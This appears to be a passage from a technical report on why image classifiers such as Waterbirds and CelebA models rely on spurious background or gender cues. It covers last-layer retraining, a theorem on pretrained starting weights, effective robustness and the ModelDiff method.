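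A network can have low worst-group accuracy even when the bird feature is readable from its representation. In three-run averages from Izmailov and colleagues, refitting only the final layer of ordinarily fine-tuned networks raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 44.0% to 89.4% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it rose only from 67.5% to 72.6%, so the final layer accounts for much less of the failure on that dataset.

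Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds. They also tested each network, without refitting anything, on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | WGA on birds with backgrounds | WGA on birds against grey |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds balanced (50%) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Backgrounds match the label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
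| Backgrounds match the label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds against grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any conflict examples, and it misclassifies most images in its worst group when backgrounds are present. Without backgrounds, it classifies birds almost as well as a network trained on images containing only birds.

The simplified network from earlier in the report explains both numbers. A grey background corresponds to $s=0$, which leaves only the bird term, $w_c\,a\,c$. This term has the right sign as long as the bird feature has any positive weight. The feature gets positive weight even at 100% correlation, because pretraining has made $a$ large before the first step. When backgrounds are present, the background term outweighs the bird term on conflict examples.

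Most of the bird feature in a fine-tuned network of this kind probably comes from ImageNet, so the 94% doesn't show that fine-tuning taught the network about birds. When Kirichenko's team fine-tuned on the standard dataset without its conflict examples and then refitted the final layer, worst-group accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 88.7% for the original backbone. The comparison is approximate because they used a smaller balanced set for that refit.

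The middle column needs to be read with some caution, because unfamiliar clutter can lower WGA even when a network hasn't learned the correlation. The network in the last row trained only on birds against grey, so it can't have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scores 75.2% on images with backgrounds, about the same as the network trained at 95% correlation. The first three rows can be compared fairly because those networks all trained on images with backgrounds and only the correlation differed.

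Two further tests help rule out clutter as the main cause. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) fed a Waterbirds classifier only the background of each of 1,000 test images, with the region around the bird filled in. It correctly classified 91% of landbirds on land and 97% of waterbirds on water, but only 30% and 35% of the two conflict groups, so it mostly answered according to the background. Kirichenko's team also reversed the task and had networks classify the background, with the type of bird as the cue. At 100% correlation, WGA was 36.1% with the birds present and 92.7% without them. A pretrained ResNet-50 has both features available, and whichever one is the cue can mislead it.

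The final layer gives the background so much weight, despite having a good bird feature, because doing so reduces errors on the training data. On land, the training set has 3,498 landbirds and only 56 waterbirds, a ratio of 62 to 1. To make as few mistakes as possible, a classifier should predict "waterbird" on land only if the bird's appearance is more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. On water, it should predict "landbird" only if the appearance is more than 5.7 times as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird. If the groups were equal in size, both thresholds would be 1.

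The thresholds matter because the features don't identify every bird with near certainty. For a gull at an awkward angle, the features may favor "waterbird" by only 20 to 1, which is too little to meet the threshold on a land background, so the classifier gets the gull wrong. A final layer that is close to ideal for its training data can therefore be misweighted for the conflict examples.

Training settings also matter. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. In one comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, making it ten times stronger cut ordinary WGA on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 24.1%, while retrained WGA fell only from 92.9% to 88.0%. The 24.1% seems to come from a single run, but Izmailov's team found a similar pattern across 78 networks. Retrained WGA rose steadily with average accuracy, while many networks had an ordinary WGA near 20% whatever their average accuracy.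 Ordinary WGA is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a fine-tuned network's features.

### The same failure with frozen features

This failure can occur without any change to the extractor. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features of three backbones, using the skewed Waterbirds training set. They compared these with classifiers fitted to test images in which each background was equally common, and scored each classifier on images it had not been fitted to.

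| Frozen backbone | WGA, fitted to skewed data | WGA, fitted to balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 94.6% |

Each row uses one set of features, so the gap comes from the linear layer's training data. The last column isn't a strict upper bound, though Darbinyan and colleagues call it an upper bound. They fitted their classifiers without penalizing the weights, and Kirichenko's team got 88.7% from a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 with a weight penalty and fully balanced groups.

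The gap shrinks from 23 points for ResNet-50 to 6 for DINOv2, a backbone pretrained without labels. The 62-to-1 threshold would explain this, since better features provide evidence that strong for more of the birds. But a stronger backbone does not always help. *Stranger Things* (2026) compared accuracy on objects in typical and atypical surroundings, again with a linear layer on frozen features. The gap grew from 19.3 points with the first version of DINO to 21.5 with the second and 23.9 with the third. Changing only the images used to train the final layer cut the third version's gap to 6.0 points, so even there most of the gap came from the final layer's training.

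Accuracy is lowest for waterbirds on land, as expected from the thresholds. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) fitted a balanced logistic classifier to frozen features from a small ImageNet network. The classifier was right on 97.3% of landbirds on land and 56.5% of waterbirds on land. If the balancing covered only the two labels, as seems likely, it would have lowered the threshold on land from 62:1 to about 19:1, and the background would still have a lot of influence.

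The effect also appears, more weakly, in ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a linear layer on frozen ResNet-50 features of unaltered ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. The layer classified 92% of images correctly when objects appeared alone on a black background and 86% when they appeared on randomly chosen backgrounds.

A model can do badly on the conflict groups even with no target training. CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), one version of CLIP had a WGA of 47.2% on Waterbirds when used this way. Captioned photographs of gulls presumably tend to show water, so CLIP may have learned the correlation during pretraining. It may instead represent the meaning of "waterbird" only vaguely, and WGA alone isn't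 enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A final layer can weight the bird and the background separately even if individual entries in the feature list mix them, as long as the two occupy different directions in feature space. Darbinyan and colleagues scored how strongly each entry responds to pixels of the bird rather than the background. For ResNet-50, keeping only the 100 most bird-related of the 2,048 entries raised WGA from 60.2% to 67.7%. For DINOv2, keeping the top 100 lowered it from 88.5% to 79.8%, which suggests that its entries mix the two. But a linear transformation, trained with group labels to collect the bird information in one place, raised DINOv2's WGA to 93.5%, so the bird and the background do occupy different directions in its feature space.

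### When fine-tuning damages the inherited feature

In all these comparisons, fine-tuning improved the backbone's core feature or left it about the same. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, found that fine-tuning can also make the core feature worse, depending on how noisy the core feature and the cue are, meaning how often each disagrees with the label. The core feature disagrees with the label when someone labels a gull "landbird", for example, and the background cue disagrees with it in 5% of Waterbirds training images. Fine-tuning can distort pretrained features for other reasons too.

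Their theory concerns a two-layer linear network that predicts a number $y$. Reduced to one dimension, the training data have a core signal $u$ and a cue $s$ with

$$y = u+\varepsilon_{core},\qquad s = y+\varepsilon_{spu},$$

where the two noise terms are independent, with variances $\eta_{core}^2$ and $\eta_{spu}^2$. The cue follows the label, including the label's mistakes. This could happen in practice if annotators glance at the background whenever a bird is hard to make out.

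Suppose that the network predicts $\alpha u+(1-\alpha)s$. Its error is $-\alpha\,\varepsilon_{core}+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_{spu}$, and the average squared error is smallest at

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2+\eta_{spu}^2}.$$

This is the usual rule for combining two noisy measurements, which gives less weight to the noisier one. If the core feature is twice as noisy as the cue, ordinary training gives the core feature a weight of only 0.2.

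At test time the cue no longer depends on the label, so $s$ is just $\varepsilon_{spu}$. Retraining can't simply set the cue's weight to zero here, because the extractor has blended the core signal and the cue into a single feature, and the final layer can only rescale the blend. Multiplying it by $1/\alpha$ restores the core signal to full strength but amplifies the cue's noise as well. The expected squared error becomes

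$$\eta_{core}^2\left(1+\frac{\eta_{core}^2}{\eta_{spu}^2}\right),$$

compared with $\eta_{core}^2$ for the best possible predictor. Ye and colleagues prove that last-layer retraining approaches this level or better when the core feature is less noisy than the cue. With half as much noise, for instance, the error is at most 25% above the optimum. When the core feature is noisier than the cue, they prove a lower bound instead, and the error can be many times the optimum.

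They tested the idea on ImageNet backbones by flipping labels. On Waterbirds they flipped up to 10% of the labels, in a pattern that kept the cue's noise at 5%, and compared retrained WGA before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They computed WGA over the two backgrounds rather than the four groups, so their scores are higher than the others in this section. With no flipped labels, fine-tuning raised the score by 1.8 points. With 6% flipped, just above the cue's 5% noise, fine-tuning lowered the score, and with 10% flipped it lowered the score by 5.5 points.

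On Dominoes, with cars and trucks as the core feature and digits as the spurious cue, fine-tuning improved performance by an average of 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy than the cue. In the worst settings, it reduced performance by 12 points.

CelebA did not show the same crossover. The experimenters removed most of the non-blond women to make gender a strong cue with about 6% noise. As they flipped up to 10% of the labels, the benefit of fine-tuning shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. This is consistent with the theorems, which compare the fine-tuned features with the best possible predictor, not with the backbone's original features. An ImageNet backbone's hair-color feature is mediocre, so fine-tuning can improve it and still fall well short of the optimum.

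The theorems also assume random starting weights, unlimited data and a linear network. They describe the result of long training, whereas a short fine-tuning run may stop before it has erased much of what the backbone had learned. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorems that fine-tuning damages inherited features.

In standard Waterbirds, the bird is probably still a better predictor of the label than the background is. If the 200 or so species are equally common, the three mislabeled ones make up roughly 1.5% of the images, well below the 5% whose background doesn't match the label.

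The remedy that Ye and colleagues propose is to protect part of the inherited representation:

1. Run the training images through the pretrained backbone and use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, to select a set of features without looking at the labels.
2. Freeze those features. In the main experiments they make up a quarter of the total.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the backbone to supply the rest, training it together with a final layer that reads both sets.
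4. Refit the final layer on data from the test environment, where the correlation no longer holds.

On Waterbirds with 10% of labels flipped, this method scored 92.4%, against 87.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. With clean labels it was slightly worse, at 94.5% against 95.0%. Freezing all the selected features and fine-tuning none gave 93.2% with clean labels and 93.1% with 10% flipped. The refit used noisy labels in every case, so most of the drop under ordinary fine-tuning must come from changes to the extractor.

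In this form, the method must start from a pretrained network. Ye and colleagues note that principal component analysis won't work on a network with random weights, because such a network has no useful features to preserve.

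## What the starting weights decide and what the training data decide

A fine-tuned network can represent the bird well and still classify the image by its background. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) offers the rule of thumb that pretraining helps a network with kinds of input that were absent from the training data, but doesn't stop it from exploiting a bias in that data. The paper supports this rule with a theorem about a linear model and experiments on image networks.

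### A theorem about logistic regression

The theorem concerns logistic regression, which amounts to training only the final layer of a network with frozen features. Gradient descent starts at weights $w_{init}$, either random or pretrained, and lowers the logistic loss $L(w)$, summed over the training examples.

The theorem assumes that the training inputs all lie in a subspace $W_{ref}$ with fewer dimensions than there are features, so at least one combination of features never varies in the training data. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum. The loss has no minimum if some weights classify every training example correctly, because scaling those weights up keeps lowering it.

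With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then converges to

$$\hat w = w^*_{ref}+\mathrm{proj}_{W_{ref}^{\perp}}\,w_{init}.$$

The first term, $w^*_{ref}$, is the one set of weights in the subspace that minimizes the loss, and it depends only on the training data. The second term is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the subspace, and training does not change this part.

The proof rests on the form of the gradient. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

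$$-\nabla L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)} y\,\sigma(-y\,w^\top x)\,x,$$

which is a weighted sum of training inputs and therefore lies inside the subspace. No step can change the perpendicular part of the weights. That part also has no effect on the training loss, since it adds zero to the score of every training example. Inside the subspace the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum and every start leads there.

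The choice of starting weights can therefore affect the score only for inputs outside the subspace.

### The theorem applied to birds and backgrounds

This example uses a linear model with two features, the background and the bird, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$ as in the simplified network. The training set contains only waterbirds on water, with input $(1,1)$, and landbirds on land, with input $(-1,-1)$. Ten percent of the labels are wrong so that the loss has a minimum.

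All the inputs lie on one line. The score of a waterbird on water is $w_{background}+w_{bird}$, and the loss is lowest when the model gives the label "waterbird" a probability of 90%, which happens at

$$w_{background}+w_{bird}=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\ln 9\approx 2.197.$$

The training data determine only the sum of the two weights. Each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. That difference determines the model's output for a landbird on water, whose input is $(1,-1)$.

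| Starting weights | Final weights | Score for a landbird on water | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0.10, 2.10) | −2 | "landbird", following the bird |
| (2, 0) | (2.10, 0.10) | +2 | "waterbird", following the background |
| (0, 0) | (1.10, 1.10) | 0 | undecided |

The three models have the same training loss, and each training image gets the same score from all three. Testing them on data with the same perfect correlation could not reveal any difference between them.

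When some conflict images are added to the training set, the inputs span the whole plane instead of a single line. No direction is then perpendicular to all of them, so the second term of the theorem disappears. Training reaches the same final weights from any starting weights, and those final weights may or may not favor the bird.

If the labels of the conflict images follow the bird with the same 10% error rate, the final weights are $(0, 2.20)$. The model ignores the background, however rare the conflict images are. But suppose that the labels are correct and the features are imperfect: the extractor misreads the bird in 10% of images, and the background independently fails to match the label in 5%. The final weights are then

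$$\Big(\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05},\ \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\Big)\approx(2.94,\ 2.20),$$

and the model calls a landbird on water a "waterbird". It does so even if it started at $(0,2)$, where it relied on the bird alone. In this linear model, then, pretrained weights can settle a task that the data leave fully ambiguous, but they can't correct for a bias that the data contain.

### How 95% correlation differs from 100%

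In theory, lowering the correlation from 100% to 99.9% matters more than lowering it from 99.9% to 95%. At 100%, the cue and the core feature are interchangeable in training, so the starting weights determine which one the model relies on. At any lower correlation, the training data determine the endpoint. The starting weights may also determine which goal an agent learns when its intended goal always coincides with another goal in training.

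The theorem only describes the end of training, however, and the time needed to get there depends on how many conflict images there are. Take the version of the example in which all labels follow the bird with 10% errors, and let $\epsilon$ be the share of conflict images. With the average loss, the sum $u$ of the two weights and the difference $v=w_{bird}-w_{background}$ change at the rates

$$\dot u = 2(1-\epsilon)\big(0.9-\sigma(u)\big),\qquad \dot v = 2\epsilon\,\big(0.9-\sigma(v)\big).$$

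A model that starts at $(2,0)$ switches from the background to the bird when $v$ crosses zero. This takes about 34 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) when 5% of the images are conflict images, 168 units when 1% are, and 1,680 when 0.1% are. If training stops earlier, the model still follows the background. When training is short, a correlation of 99.9% can therefore have much the same effect as one of 100%.

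The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a pretrained model will resolve an ambiguous task correctly. A pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds at 100% correlation still misclassified most of its worst group. This may be partly because experimenters usually attach a new final layer with random weights, so pretraining doesn't supply that layer's $w_{init}$ and can act only through the features.

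Feature strength matters even when the final layer starts at zero. If the backbone represents the background with strength $d$ and the bird with strength $a$, the final layer's inputs in the fully ambiguous task are $\pm(d,a)$. The trained weights are then proportional to $(d,a)$, and the background and bird contribute to the score in the ratio $d^2:a^2$. If the backbone represents one feature twice as strongly as the other, that feature supplies four-fifths of the score.

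### Tests on ImageNet

To apply the idea to real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift, meaning a change between the training data and the data a model is later used on. An in-support shift changes only how often the kinds of input seen in training occur. Their example is a classifier trained on cats that are mostly indoors and dogs that are mostly outdoors, then tested where the pattern is reversed. An out-of-support shift introduces kinds of input absent from training, such as night photographs for a model trained on daytime ones. The shift in standard Waterbirds is in-support because all four combinations of bird and background occur in training, but it would be out-of-support if bird and background were 100% correlated there.

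Pretraining usually raises accuracy everywhere, so the team needed a measure that separates robustness from general skill. For many shifts, the accuracy of from-scratch models on the shifted data is closely predictable from their accuracy on ordinary data. After a standard rescaling by $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, the relationship is close to a straight line with some slope $a$ and intercept $b$. Effective robustness is the distance of a model $M$ above that line:

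$$\mathrm{ER}(M)=\mathrm{Acc}_{shift}(M)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{ref}(M))+b\big).$$

Suppose from-scratch models with 80% ordinary accuracy reach 60% on the shifted data, and those with 85% reach 66%. A pretrained model that scores 85% and 66% does better on both tests than the first group, but its effective robustness is zero.

The team fitted the line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, a collection of drawings of the same classes. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, none had more than 1.8 points of it. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

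The experiments used four distribution shifts of known type, created by altering ImageNet. The models were fine-tuned vision transformers with two kinds of pretraining, one of them CLIP.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tints | In-support | Near zero |
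| Label shift | Half of the classes supply 20% of the images | The same classes supply 80% | In-support | Near zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tints | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The pattern held for most strengths of the bias, except that pretraining gave some effective robustness when the tint matched the class in 90% of training images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this shift is close to out-of-support, so a pretrained model benefits by generalizing better from the few randomly tinted images. The slow approach to the endpoint in the worked example would also support this explanation. Waterbirds, at 95%, is closer to this exception than to the 50% tint in the main experiment.

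When CLIP was fine-tuned with a low learning rate or for few epochs, it kept substantial effective robustness even on the spurious tint shift, but it was usually less accurate on both ordinary and shifted images. This is what one would expect if the fine-tuning data override the influence of the starting weights only gradually.

Natural shifts are harder to sort. The team trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from those in a shifted dataset, then used it to estimate how likely each shifted image was to come from ImageNet relative to the shifted dataset. They counted an image as out-of-support if this ratio was below one fifth.

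| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, sculptures) | 588 | 29,412 |

On Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. Reweighting the out-of-support images to match the in-support ones in difficulty shrank the gap, but it remained large. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was low on both parts. The method labeled four-fifths of ImageNet-V2 as out-of-support, but those images are hard to tell from the rest by eye, so the label doesn't reliably identify images that require extrapolation. The in-support result for Sketch also rests on only 162 images. The synthetic shifts are stronger evidence because their type is known by construction.

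In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) evaluated 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets and found that a model which improves on one kind of shift tends to improve on others. This need not contradict the sharp division above. In their example of a spurious correlation, every square in the training set is red and every ellipse is yellow, so a yellow square at test time is a new combination. That makes the shift out-of-support, and under the rule of thumb, pretraining can help with such shifts.

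### Changing the data

If the training data determine how much a model relies on the cue, changing the data or their weighting should help even when the features stay much the same. Group DRO, developed by Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. When Izmailov and colleagues applied it to Waterbirds with the usual pretrained ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose to 90.6%, close to what last-layer retraining achieves on an ordinarily trained network. Retraining the last layer of the group DRO network brought no further gain. Reweighting the groups had improved the last layer and left the features about as good as before.

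The gain from group DRO depended on stopping early. In most runs, WGA was much lower by the end of training, though last-layer retraining could restore it. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar decline with methods that balance the classes by repeating examples from the smaller class or weighting them more heavily in the loss. These results expose a weakness in the theorem's second assumption. If a model's loss has a minimum, reweighting the examples moves it permanently, but a large network can fit every training example regardless of its weight, and the effect of the weights can then fade.

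Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether pretraining and last-layer retraining fix different errors. They used FMoW, a satellite image dataset in which a model must handle newer images and perform well in every region of the world. Their baseline was 100 ResNet-50s trained from scratch on 25% to 100% of the data. Fine-tuning a CLIP ResNet-50 and last-layer retraining each gave some effective robustness in worst-group accuracy, and combining them gave more than either alone.

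They also listed the test images that the baseline usually got wrong and each method usually got right. The lists for pretraining and retraining overlapped little, and combining the two methods corrected most of the images on both. This fits the idea that pretraining helps with the newer images and retraining with the neglected regions. However, the images used for retraining are also newer than the training set, so the two effects aren't cleanly separated. Izmailov and colleagues note that retraining on FMoW also adapts the final layer to the change over time.

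A synthetic version on CIFAR-10 introduces the two problems through separate changes to the images. In training, 80% of the images had a tint specific to their class. The test images had random tints and a black border that no training image had. The team used randomly tinted training images to address the bias and pretraining to address the unfamiliar border. Each remedy helped, and using both gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness. The two remedies overlapped more in the images they corrected than they did on FMoW, perhaps because every test image posed both problems.

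### Sixty-four photographs of women

The CelebA experiment shows most directly how much the fine-tuning data matter. The task is again to recognize blond hair, with gender as the spurious cue. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the full training set, it had very little effective robustness compared with models trained from scratch. They then replaced the training set with a tiny one that they built themselves.

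1. Take 32 photographs of women.
2. Use an image-editing model to change each woman's hair from blond to brown or black, or from brown or black to blond.
3. Keep only the edits inside the hair region and blend them into the original photograph, because the editing model sometimes changed skin tone or eye color too.
4. Fine-tune CLIP on the 64 originals and edited copies.

The resulting models had high accuracy and high effective robustness, averaged over 64 random versions of the dataset. Models trained from scratch on this kind of data were also robust for their accuracy, but they were far less accurate, even when trained on many more images.

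The 64 training images contain no men, yet the worst group in CelebA is usually blond men. Because gender is the same in every image, it can't help to separate the labels, and fine-tuning should do little to change how the network treats men. The network's behavior on men therefore depends mostly on CLIP's pretraining. Consistent with this, for a given accuracy on women, the fine-tuned CLIP did better on men than the from-scratch models. The edited pairs also remove other cues, such as age and hairstyle, because each face appears once with each label.

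Editing the images helped but was not essential. In a simpler version, fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also gave a robust and accurate model. In both versions, CLIP was already a working classifier before fine-tuning, with a final layer derived from the words "blond" and "non-blond". Some of the robustness may therefore have already been present, and the 64 images may only have improved accuracy without introducing a bias. Either way, the full CelebA training set gave a less robust model than a set about 2,500 times smaller.

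### Why better backbones still have higher worst-group accuracy

These results seem to conflict with evidence from Izmailov and colleagues that better backbones have higher WGA. After retraining, WGA rose almost linearly with ordinary accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and FMoW. Even without retraining, a large ConvNeXt reached a WGA of 88.9% on Waterbirds, 20 points above the usual ResNet-50.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what was measured. Effective robustness compares models at the same ordinary accuracy, so it excludes any gain in WGA that from-scratch models with that accuracy would also show. Izmailov's team did not hold accuracy fixed. They also measured WGA after refitting the final layer on balanced data, which removes most of the bias that, according to the rule of thumb, pretraining can't fix.

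The two-feature model shows how a better backbone can help without any effective robustness. With a bird feature that is wrong in 10% of images and a background that misleads in 5%, the final weights were $(2.94, 2.20)$. That model always follows the background, so its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its WGA is 0%. Now suppose that a better backbone misreads the bird in only 1% of images. The training data are just as biased as before, but the weights become

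$$\Big(\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05},\ \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}\Big)\approx(2.94,\ 4.60).$$

The new model relies on the bird and scores 99% on every group. But a from-scratch model with 99% ordinary accuracy would also have to get most conflict images right, since using the background alone gives only 95%. At equal ordinary accuracy, the pretrained model has no advantage. The theorem doesn't cover improvements from a new backbone, which changes the features, because it compares different starting weights on the same features.

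By the same arithmetic, a network can have high ordinary accuracy on Waterbirds but a low WGA. A network with 97% ordinary accuracy must classify at least 40% of the conflict images correctly, because they make up 5% of the data. But waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the data, so a network could misclassify 80% of them and still have an ordinary accuracy of 99%. This helps explain why so many of the Waterbirds networks had a WGA near 20% before retraining. WGA did not always rise with ordinary accuracy on CelebA either. The best WGA before retraining, 51%, came from a ResNet-101 with an ordinary accuracy of 95.45%, while a ConvNeXt XLarge with 96.2% had a lower WGA.

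Effective robustness is also hard to measure on Waterbirds. The from-scratch ResNet-50 in Kirichenko's experiments had an ordinary accuracy of only 88%, so a line fitted to such networks would have to extend far beyond its data to reach the accuracy of a good pretrained network. WGA is more useful for choosing a model to deploy, but effective robustness is better for testing whether pretraining changes a model's reliance on the cue beyond making the model more accurate.

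### When the features change during fine-tuning

The theorem's features are fixed, but full fine-tuning changes them. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, studied this kind of change in a diagonal linear network, a very simple model where each input feature $i$ passes through its own hidden weight and its own output weight. The product of the two weights is the feature's overall coefficient $\beta_i$. Pretraining leaves large hidden weights on the features it used. Fine-tuning then starts with new output weights of size $\gamma$. Each output weight learns at a speed proportional to the hidden weight that feeds it, so at first the network learns faster from the features that mattered in pretraining.

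If the network starts pretraining with tiny weights and eventually fits the fine-tuning data exactly, it ends at the solution that minimizes

$$\sum_i k_i\,q\!\left(\frac{2\beta_i}{k_i}\right),\qquad k_i=|\beta_i^{pre}|+\gamma^2,\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}(z/2)$$

among all the solutions that fit. A large pretrained coefficient $\beta_i^{pre}$ makes a feature cheap to use. The formula only chooses among solutions that fit the data equally well, so pretraining has no influence if just one solution fits. In this respect the division between start and data is the same as in the logistic regression theorem, although the network now learns its features.

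In the fully ambiguous bird task, the data fix only the sum of the two coefficients. At the minimum, each feature's share of that sum is proportional to its $k_i$. If pretraining left a coefficient of 4 on the bird and 1 on the background, and $\gamma$ is near zero, the bird supplies 80% of the score. With $\gamma^2=100$, the same coefficients give shares in the ratio 104 to 101, so pretraining has almost no effect.

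Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended the analysis to networks that start pretraining with weights of any size. Pretraining changes large starting weights only slightly relative to their size, so the resulting weights contain little information about which features were useful. By their formula, a starting scale of 10 cuts the bird's share in the same example from 80% to 51%. A pretrained network can therefore behave in fine-tuning almost as if it had never been pretrained, even when the pretraining task used exactly the right feature.

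Both papers also describe an intermediate regime, which Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection, where the network relies on a small subset of its inherited features. This could reduce or increase reliance on a spurious cue, depending on whether the subset contains features of the bird or the background. The image experiments don't show which is more likely because they didn't include an added spurious cue. Both teams pretrained networks on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them to distinguish the other two. Shrinking a ResNet's weights before fine-tuning improved its accuracy in Lippl and Lindsey's tests, while a vision transformer did best with its weights unchanged.

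The theory is less developed for nonlinear networks. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative signals to zero, Lippl and Lindsey analyzed the solution that changes the pretrained weights least. Gradient descent may not find that solution, but their simulations showed that fine-tuning can benefit from pretrained features that are similar but not identical to the ones it needs. This is usually the case with an ImageNet backbone, which has learned to recognize pelicans and albatrosses but was never trained on the category "waterbird".

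*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* reports that real networks also forget during fine-tuning. The logistic regression model cannot reproduce this, because training leaves unchanged the part of the starting weights that the data do not constrain.

According to this 2024 paper, models pretrained on the largest datasets, such as LAION-2B with its two billion captioned images, ended up less robust after ordinary fine-tuning than models pretrained on smaller ones. Models that start out more robust have more robustness to lose, but that can't fully explain the result, because some models pretrained on ImageNet-21k started out about as robust and lost much less.

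Unwanted sensitivities learned in pretraining can also survive fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 that remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. Nothing in the CIFAR-10 images penalized this sensitivity, and a network trained from scratch on them never acquired it.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model in which one component attended to text annotations in the corners of 123 test images before fine-tuning. After the whole network was fine-tuned, it still did so in 121 of them. The paper attributes this to the annotations' correlation with disease in the training data, which means that nothing in fine-tuning discourages the behavior. The logistic regression theorem suggests that the role of the starting weights depends on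 whether the annotations add predictive information. If the annotations were fully redundant with the medical signs, the behavior could persist simply because the network started with it. If they predict disease beyond what the network can detect in the lungs, training on these data would produce the behavior from any starting weights, and a cleaner backbone would not remove it.

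## How pretraining changes which cue a model prefers

Waterbirds has one deliberately planted cue, the background, but its photographs contain others. To find them, Shah and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained from scratch with ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, without choosing in advance which features to test. They found that yellow pushes the networks trained from scratch toward predicting "landbird", while human faces have that effect on the pretrained ones.

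### How ModelDiff finds a difference

ModelDiff, a five-step method, compares two training procedures by the training images that each depends on. If a network recognizes some landbirds by their yellow color, removing images of yellow objects from its training set should change its predictions on yellow test birds. Removing them should have less effect on a network that recognizes those birds by shape.

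1. Estimate how each training image influences each prediction. Train many networks on random halves $S'$ of the training set, and record how well each one does on a test image $x$. Then fit a linear approximation,

$$f(x,S')\approx\theta_x\cdot\mathbf{1}_{S'},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$ has a 1 for every training image in the half and a 0 for every other image. The fitted list $\theta_x$ contains one influence per training image. On Waterbirds this step took 50,000 networks for each training procedure.

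2. Remove the influence that the two procedures share. Scale both lists to length 1, then subtract from the first list its projection onto the second:

$$\theta_x^{(1\setminus 2)}=\theta_x^{(1)}-\mathrm{proj}_{\theta_x^{(2)}}\,\theta_x^{(1)}.$$

If there are only two training images, and their influences are $(0.8, 0.6)$ under the first procedure and $(1, 0)$ under the second, the remainder is $(0, 0.6)$. The second image therefore matters only under the first procedure.

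3. Find the test images that stand out. Principal component analysis of the remainders finds combinations of training images that affect many predictions under one procedure but not the other. The test images that match a combination most closely form a group.
4. Look at the group and guess what its images have in common.
5. Edit test images to add that feature, and measure how the average confidence of each kind of network changes.

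The editing step is essential because the images in a group may share several features, and only an edit tests one of them separately.

### A yellow patch and a human face

One group of Waterbirds images showed yellow landbirds, and another showed landbirds with human faces in the background. CLIP captioned the first group with "yellow", "canary" and "lemon", and the second with "florists", "florist" and "faces". Shah's team then pasted yellow squares into the test images and, in a separate test, pasted faces into the backgrounds. They averaged the results over all test images and 500 networks of each kind.

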